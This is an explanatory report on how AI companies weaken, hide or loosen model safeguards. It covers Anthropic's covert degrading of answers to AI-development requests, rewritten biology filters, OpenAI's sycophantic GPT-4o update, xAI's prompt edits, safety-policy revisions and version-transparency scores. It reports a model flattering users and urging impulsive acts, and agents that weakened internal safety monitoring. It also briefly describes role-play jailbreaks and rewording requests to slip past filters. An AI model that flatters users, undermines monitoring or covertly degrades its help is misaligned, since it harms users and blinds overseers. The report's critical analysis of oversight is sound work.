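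### The hidden safeguard

A fourth safeguard covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Anthropic worried about helping other developers move faster if their models might pose the same risks as its own but lack equal protections. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but those terms do little to stop the people most willing to break them.

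For these requests, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well, rather than refuse or fall back. In the original wording, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it might do this by, for example, altering the user's prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of weights. Anthropic disclosed in the card's section on model welfare that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5.

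Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% figure appeared in the original system card, and Goldman (2026) reported it at the time in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, though some accounts give 0.05%. The current card doesn't give a share of traffic because Anthropic rewrote the passage when it dropped the design.

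That average understates the effect on AI developers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. Organisations that train AI models probably send much more than their share. If they sent ten times as much, the figure would drop to 3%, still a hundred times the average.

### Backlash and reversal

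The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers criticized it within hours. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) made the most practical objection. Ready had trained a custom ranking model for a small travel app. If Claude gave bad advice on that kind of work, Ready could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Anthropic was targeting much larger projects, but it had given only examples, without defining a clear cutoff.

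Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for biology. He thought the measure protected Anthropic's market position more than anyone's safety. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Other critics worried that independent researchers could unknowingly test a deliberately weakened model.

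Anthropic backed down on June 10. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguards. Visible safeguards "can be probed", because anyone who sees a fallback can reword the request until it passes, so they have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target hidden ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. The company called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests for a while.

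thezvi accepted the reasoning but thought the conclusion badly wrong. Openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less damage, in thezvi's view, than secretly weakening 0.03% and leaving many more users to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. thezvi also pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see. That is true, but training of that kind affects every user, so testers have a fair chance of finding it. The hidden safeguard switched on only for selected requests.

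The visible filter catches more requests, but it also lets people trying to evade it see when they have failed, so it is unclear whether the reversal tightened or loosened the protection. The change is documented, because the old wording survives in quotations and Anthropic noted the replacement in the card's changelog. Anthropic also described the original safeguard at launch, so that was not a silent update. But it disclosed only the policy, and users could not find out whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer.

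There was little time to see how well the visible version worked. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available again by the time Anthropic changed the biology filter in August.

### The August change, step by step

Anthropic trains the biology classifier using what it calls a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Over several weeks, it rewrote these rules to exempt benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules, and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) while letting more benign requests through.

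In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. Constantin (2026) fairly described the change as "a rewrite, not a removal" in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

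Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the launch filter with a wide safety margin, where it blocked requests that were very likely benign. In August, the company moved the boundary to allow many of these requests. It also said that the classifier had become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary could let more harmful requests through, but the 85% figure combines both changes, and Anthropic didn't say how much each contributed.

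The model that answers blocked requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August, because Anthropic had designed the fallback to use its latest Opus model. Each new Opus release therefore changes the responses users get to blocked requests, even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology, but the August announcement did not compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8.

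The update counts as a loosening that Anthropic announced when it made it. The fall in fallbacks is *measured*, though only by Anthropic.

### Who noticed the difference

In a footnote, Anthropic also estimated that total fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity, would fall by 67% on Claude.ai (the chat app), 55% on Cowork (an agent for office tasks), 17% on Claude Code (a programming tool) and 7% on the developer platform. Readers can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the blocking had been due to biology.

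If Claude.ai had 100 fallbacks before the update, and biology fallbacks fell by 85% while the others stayed the same, a total drop of 67 would mean that about 79 of the original 100 were for biology (67 ÷ 0.85). About 12 biology fallbacks and 21 others would remain after the update.

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
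| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

*The last two columns are calculated, assuming an 85% cut in biology fallbacks on every product.*

Anthropic's 85% figure covers all its products, so the cut on any one of them may have been larger or smaller. But if the other fallbacks stayed the same, biology's share before the update must have been at least as large as the total fall. Even if the update had removed every biology fallback on Claude.ai, biology would have caused 67% of the total before the update.

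People using the chat app therefore got most of the benefit. Claude Code users would have seen only about one in six fallbacks disappear, rather than the reported 85%. Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks on any product, so the percentages don't show how many requests were involved.

### Cybersecurity in September, and Fable 5.2

Most of the remaining fallbacks in Claude Code probably concerned cybersecurity, and Anthropic loosened that filter next. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and said on X that it had "improved our safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If cybersecurity had caused all of Claude Code's other fallbacks and every user had seen the full 60% reduction, the two updates together would have cut its fallbacks by about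 65%. The real reduction was probably smaller, since Anthropic promised fewer interventions only to some users.

Axios also listed 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions. This appears to repeat the August figure, because a second 85% cut would have left only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks.

The September change is harder to assess than the August one. Axios did not report which users would benefit or how Anthropic had changed the classifier. Anthropic used "improved" to mean that users were less likely to trigger the safeguards, which does not account for harmful requests they miss. Anthropic also released a new model at the same time, so anyone comparing Fable before and after would have been testing two changes at once.

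Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic described its cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong, which doesn't show whether they had been loosened, tightened or left unchanged. Organisations in those fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, so a user's protections now depend partly on who Anthropic believes the user to be.

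### The missing miss rate

Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for the old classifier or the new one. It said the new one would "generally" trigger on harmful content, which could mean it catches 99% of that content or 80%.

The drop in fallbacks isn't enough to tell whether the filter still catches dangerous requests, because those requests are so rare. In a made-up example, the launch filter sends 100,000 biology requests to the older model, ten of them from people planning harm. The updated filter sends 15,000. If those include all ten dangerous requests, fallbacks have fallen by 85%. If all ten now reach Fable 5 instead, 14,990 fallbacks remain, and the drop still rounds to 85%.

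Better evidence would come from running the same harmful prompts, including some disguised as ordinary research, through both classifiers. Anthropic could publish each classifier's miss rate, the number of prompts and who wrote them while keeping the prompts secret. SecureBio's figures for GPT-6 Astra came closer to this.

An updated risk assessment would help too. In June, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its previous models. It counted Fable 5's new classifiers among the measures that reduced the risk. In August, it announced a change to one of those measures without giving a new overall risk judgement.

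### The case for loosening, and the doubts

Anthropic mainly argues that a broad filter let it release Fable 5 in June, while waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The filter's early mistakes mostly affected people with harmless questions, who still got an answer from Opus. Anthropic had also said at launch that it would make the filters more precise, so the August update followed a public plan.

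The kinds of request that Anthropic unblocked are also reassuring. Help with reading a cholesterol test is of little use to someone trying to build a weapon, and Anthropic still blocked the subjects closest to weapons work.

Anthropic itself gave one reason for doubt when it warned that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A well-disguised request would probably fall in the safety margin, among the questions that look very likely to be benign, and Anthropic had just begun letting many of those through. The new classifier might still catch such requests, but confirming that would require a test with disguised prompts.

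A miss by the filters may also do more harm than Anthropic's official assessment implies. The company concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models did. thezvi thinks the model has probably passed the point the threshold was meant to guard. The strongest evidence is an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams working on a defensive problem are limited evidence about weapons, but Anthropic also called this the strongest signal from any single evaluation.

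Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen the filters. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These incentives don't make the update a mistake, but they are a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to measure the miss rate.

Much of the public criticism was that the filter still blocked too much. Constantin quoted one observer who joked after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Biologists developing drugs had a more serious complaint. Without special access, their dual-use questions still went to Opus 5, even though Anthropic sees AI's greatest opportunity in biology and medicine.

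## Who decides inside a company, and on what grounds?

Companies rarely explain how they approved a particular change to a safeguard. The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In both accounts, OpenAI's managers approved the update because it scored well in tests and trial users liked it, despite unease among staff.

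### The usual path of a change

A change to a chatbot typically goes through the steps below. The middle steps come from OpenAI's description of its own reviews, and other companies may combine or reorder them.

| Step | What happens | How a safeguard can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or metric | Users complain, or a usage figure disappoints | People complain about blocked requests, but rarely about harmful ones that got through |
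| Proposal | A team drafts new rules, settings or training data | The team bundles the change with others, which hides its effect |
| Offline tests | Staff run fixed sets of questions on the new version | No test covers the safeguard |
| Trial | A small share of users get the new version (an A/B test) | Users prefer the version with less protection |
| Sign-off | Managers decide whether to release it | Good numbers outweigh testers' doubts |
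| Release | Everyone gets the new version | The notice doesn't mention the safeguard, so outsiders don't know to check it |
| Monitoring | Staff watch complaints and usage | Staff are looking for other kinds of harm |

A small change, such as an edit to a system prompt, can skip most of this, and a colleague's review may then be the only check.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each involved more training, including reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write the kinds of replies that a scoring system rates highly. The rating combines reward signals such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

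The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

Two changes to how replies are scored can each leave an honest reply ahead when tested separately, yet put a flattering one ahead when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. One proposed change gives user approval 20% of the total weight, and another gives it 30%. Tested separately, both favour the honest reply, by 7.4 to 5.8 and by 7.1 to 6.2. If the company adopts both and approval counts for 50%,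 the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5.

OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the changed model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had weakened a protection it meant the model to have.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a release test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

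The user trial also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the trial was badly suited to catching flattery, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind it had used to help train the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery in training would also do well in the trial.

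Before release, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the model by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member said the team found that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers found the behaviour slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

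OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from trial users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Its review doesn't name the person who made it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, by then in charge of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman posted on X that the company had updated the model and "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. This was a silent update by the strict definition, because users could learn that GPT-4o had changed but not which version they had or what it had lost.

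Users complained right away. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI told users they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

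OpenAI had warnings before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into them. But at the time, OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

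OpenAI's admission leaves little doubt that the April update weakened a safeguard. Its review gives no sycophancy scores from before and after the update, so the size of the change and the difference between GG and earlier versions are unknown.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI said that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

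In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. It is hard to tell whether the new launch rule contributed to this improvement, because a company that stops a bad update doesn't need to disclose it.

The promise to announce changes is easier to check, and OpenAI had trouble keeping it. In September 2025, for example, users noticed the distress router before OpenAI confirmed it was running. Announcing a router seems well within the spirit of the promise, even if a router isn't strictly a model update.

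### Bypassed at xAI, approved at Meta

OpenAI followed its process and still made a bad decision, whereas xAI blamed Grok's May 2025 posts about "white genocide" on someone bypassing its process. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said someone had circumvented code review and made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company promised extra checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team.

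In its statement, xAI blamed an individual without naming them or explaining how they got past the review. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from members of Congress, asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place.

Better enforcement of code review might have stopped the May edit, but probably not the July instruction to make "politically incorrect" claims. xAI appears to have authorised that instruction, since Musk was publicly advertising improvements to Grok the same weekend. Code review can confirm that a second person saw an edit, but predicting the edit's effect across millions of conversations requires tests, and xAI has described none for either change.

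Meta's approval process seems to have involved more people than xAI's. Global News reported, citing the document, that Meta's chief ethicist was among the staff who approved the chatbot standards that allowed romantic conversations with children. The standards told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots, so a bad rule could influence the model as well as its moderators.

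Meta later said that the passage on sexualised talk with minors was an error, according to Markey, who found its presence "inexplicable". The document was long, and the legal, policy and engineering departments may each have read only the parts that concerned them or assumed that another had checked the rest, though all three should have been looking for a rule like this. Meta's internal comments and drafts could show whether the reviewers missed the passage or debated it.

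### Intended, accidental and tolerated

OpenAI meant to remove the orange warning boxes, and Anthropic meant to let Fable 5 answer more biology questions. When staff choose to weaken a particular safeguard, they can test the effect and announce it.

ChatGPT's sycophancy was a side effect of retraining. OpenAI did not intend to make ChatGPT endorse bad ideas, and it couldn't announce a weakened safeguard before recognising the problem. Accidental loosenings are therefore more likely to go unannounced, and the company may know no more about them than its users do. xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts also describes an accident, in which a software update brought back old instructions.

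GG doesn't fit either description. Its sycophancy was presumably unintended in March, but by the end of April OpenAI knew about it and kept GG for its other strengths. Keeping a known side effect is close to a deliberate choice, though OpenAI said it was working on longer-term improvements.

None of these documents shows a company removing a safeguard to save money, although companies have a reason to do so, since every classifier and every slower, more careful model costs money to run. Review can also become cheaper. EPIC, a US privacy group, criticised Meta for turning from people to AI to assess the risks of its products. OpenAI has also built more automated tests to keep pace with more frequent model updates, though it says experts still do "deep dives". The April update is a good argument for keeping these expert reviews, since people noticed a problem that the automated tests did not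 detect.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had, in two recent cases, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, so a safeguard can now be lost without any person proposing its removal.

### The reasons companies give

Companies that remove a safeguard most often say it was blocking harmless requests. The evidence for this is good for Fable 5, which refused or rerouted nearly every biology question at launch. It is weaker for ChatGPT's warning boxes, because OpenAI called many of them unnecessary without publishing how many were.

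User demand is also real. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, some users said they had lost a friend, and by October 2025 Altman was ready to accommodate them. By the time of the protests over GPT-4o's retirement, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. A company that listens mainly to complaints could easily overestimate how large a share of its users they are. Users can also like an agreeable model that isn't safe, as trial users did with HH.

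Some companies argue that better models need fewer protections. Google gives this reason for switching off its additional filters by default, and Altman made a similar argument when he wrote that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems. Tests found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's own analysis after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This figure doesn't refute Altman, because it counts users who show these signs rather than bad replies, but it indicates how many people could be affected if he was wrong.

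### The reasons critics suspect

Critics often suspect that companies loosen safeguards to keep people using their products. For OpenAI, the evidence is fairly strong, though it comes mainly from press interviews. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important metric, and HH did well on it.

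OpenAI has said that it doesn't measure success by time spent. That can be literally true, because how often people return is a different measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended using the return rate on the grounds that people come back to a product they find useful. But people also come back to a product that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't show which reason brought them back.

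The evidence shows that OpenAI rewarded a result that sycophancy helps to produce and had no test to catch sycophancy, but it doesn't prove that the company chose HH *because* it was sycophantic. Some employees had seen the danger much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, staff argued over whether emotionally vulnerable people should rely on it. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

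Companies acknowledge competition more openly. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message, described by four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman promised a less restrictive ChatGPT. The timing suggests a link, but no published document connects the two decisions.

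There is less evidence of political pressure. xAI said the May edit directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, but the company never disclosed who wanted it. An expert quoted by Newsday worried that the people in charge of such systems can easily manipulate the version of the truth the systems give. That concern is about an owner's power over the product, not government pressure on the company. Anthropic has cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for changing its safety policy, but its complaint was that governments had failed to bind its rivals, not that anyone had ordered it to loosen a safeguard.

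### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The largest AI companies also publish policies on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. These policies set out which safeguards a model must have before release. A company that weakens its policy changes what it has promised, but may not change the product.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out on April 15, ten days before the sycophancy update. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards on high-risk models and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and planned to handle it through the Model Spec and its rules against misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism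 that this made testing for disinformation voluntary.

The new text also allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level.

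The second condition would rule out a quiet removal if OpenAI kept to it, although OpenAI could announce that requirements had changed without saying which filter it had loosened. The third is the weakest, because if a rival's model already offers dangerous help, OpenAI can argue that its own adds little to the total risk. Several companies could make this argument in turn, each citing the one before.

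### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog, so readers can trace how the policy has been loosened.

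| Version | Weakened promise |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for higher-risk models no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable |

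Anthropic disclosed all three, some more clearly than others. In its changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise it gave up in March 2025. On its main policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the same version as a set of minor clarifications and doesn't mention the abandoned promise.

Anthropic made the May revision in the same month that it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a model. It argued that the main biological danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by staff. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but narrowing the standard just as it took effect was bound to raise suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old one.

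The 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's board approved it unanimously, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements.

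Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the change a strategic announcement that Anthropic was "open for business". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, and that the prospect of a costly pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

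Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. The February text commits the company to keeping classifiers on biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. Because this is a minimum, if a product launches with a much broader filter, as Fable 5 did, Anthropic can loosen it considerably without changing the policy.

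Anthropic may have better evidence about that filter than it has published. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) mentions bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. That period includes the August rewrite of Fable 5's filter. If the bounties covered Fable 5, the results from before and after August 7 might show whether the filter became easier to bypass.

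Anthropic has also gone beyond what its policy requires. In April 2026 it added a line clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI *development* infeasible and undesirable, so the pause is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training as well as release. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

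## What can changelogs and version names prove?

Outsiders rarely see the test results and messages behind a change, so they usually have to rely on the model names, changelogs, policies and safety reports that a company publishes. These records are good evidence that a company changed a model or a rule by a certain date, but much poorer evidence that the change weakened a safeguard.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

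Abraham and Bucknall measured how much outsiders can find out by asking 29 questions about each of nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked, for instance, whether a developer can pin a version that will never change, and whether the changelog covers refusals and filters. They put four more questions to seven hosts, services such as Amazon's Bedrock that run models from several companies.

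One person scored all the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so a second scorer might have judged borderline cases differently.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23. Cohere had 22 but a slightly higher percentage, because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8, though its API was open only to selected users for part of the study.

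These totals are a poor measure of openness about safeguards, because a company can earn 12 of the 37 points for how it retires old models but only one for flagging safety-relevant changes in its changelog. The individual answers are more useful.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
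| A documented way to pin a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of changes in a model's behaviour | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names a fixed version available through the API | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
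| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall give the count for behaviour changes as four in their text but three in the score beside it. The paper's company-by-company results omit that question, so they don't show which number is right. Either way, most of the companies document new models and prices more reliably than changes to models already in use.

The zeros are the most important result, and Abraham and Bucknall searched archived pages, technical documentation and appendices for a counterexample to each one. The closest they found was Anthropic's report that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which developers can call by name. But some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the API is serving the model Anthropic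 tested, with the same prompt and classifiers.

A low score doesn't show that a company behaved badly, because the company might retest every change carefully and publish nothing about it. The scorecard also can't show how many silent updates there have been, since it covers only what companies disclose.

### Eleven models behind deepseek-chat

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) confirms the ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted behind the name deepseek-chat, and adds an eleventh.

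| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Improvements listed in the log |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions, structured output |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Reasoning, role-play |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Coding, writing, following instructions |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Maths, coding, writing |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | None |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Reasoning, web design, Chinese writing |
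| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | Speed, tool use |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English, coding |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | None |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash | None |

DeepSeek gave a version and a date for each update, so none was silent by the strict definition. But a developer who never read the changelog would have seen the same model name throughout. A researcher who tested deepseek-chat on September 20, 2025 and again ten days later would have compared models two releases apart.

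DeepSeek didn't mention refusals or filters in any of the eleven entries. Any of these releases could have made the model more or less willing to help with something dangerous without the log showing it. In the June 2024 entry, for example, DeepSeek reported that the model had become much better at playing characters on request. Role-play is a common way to get around refusals, but DeepSeek didn't report whether it had tested for that.

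DeepSeek planned to retire the name in July 2026, but it has treated newer names similarly. On July 31 it put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash, having redone only the post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. Since September 10, the same name has pointed to V4.1 Flash, an arrangement DeepSeek calls temporary. A version number in a name therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* gives a similar example, in which the host Together AI publicly announced that it was redirecting "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

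DeepSeek described a safety filter in its changelog on November 13, 2026. Developers can now turn on this filter, which checks the model's inputs and outputs and returns a marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek listed safety among the components of its own app, so developers who leave the filter off may be giving their users less protection than the app does.

### GPT-5 and its safety report

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card with test results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers could call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI never stated which dated snapshot it had tested, so a developer can't tell whether the published results describe the model they are paying for.

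OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, but still called it GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, compared the August 15 and October 3 versions on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% when users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% when they seemed too emotionally attached to ChatGPT. On extremism, it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a change too small to mean much without knowing the number of prompts.

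The improvement is consistent with the independent delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues. The addendum is a much better record than the original card because it dates both versions, but its labels, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, don't match the API snapshot either. For more than three weeks, anyone judging ChatGPT by the published safety results was reading about a model that most users no longer had. The newer model was safer in this case, but a less safe one would have been just as hard to spot.

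### How to tie a name to a model

Companies could make model names much more reliable. The host Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a string of characters computed from the files, so any change to the files changes the hash. Abraham and Bucknall explain that a researcher who records the hash during a test can later call the same version and check that it is bit-for-bit identical.

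Developers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. A hash also shows changes only to the data it was computed from. If OpenAI published one for a model's weights, it could still loosen a classifier or rewrite the system prompt without changing the hash, unless it hashed those too. It could include all three without revealing their contents, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The hash would then show that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether the safeguards had become looser or stricter.

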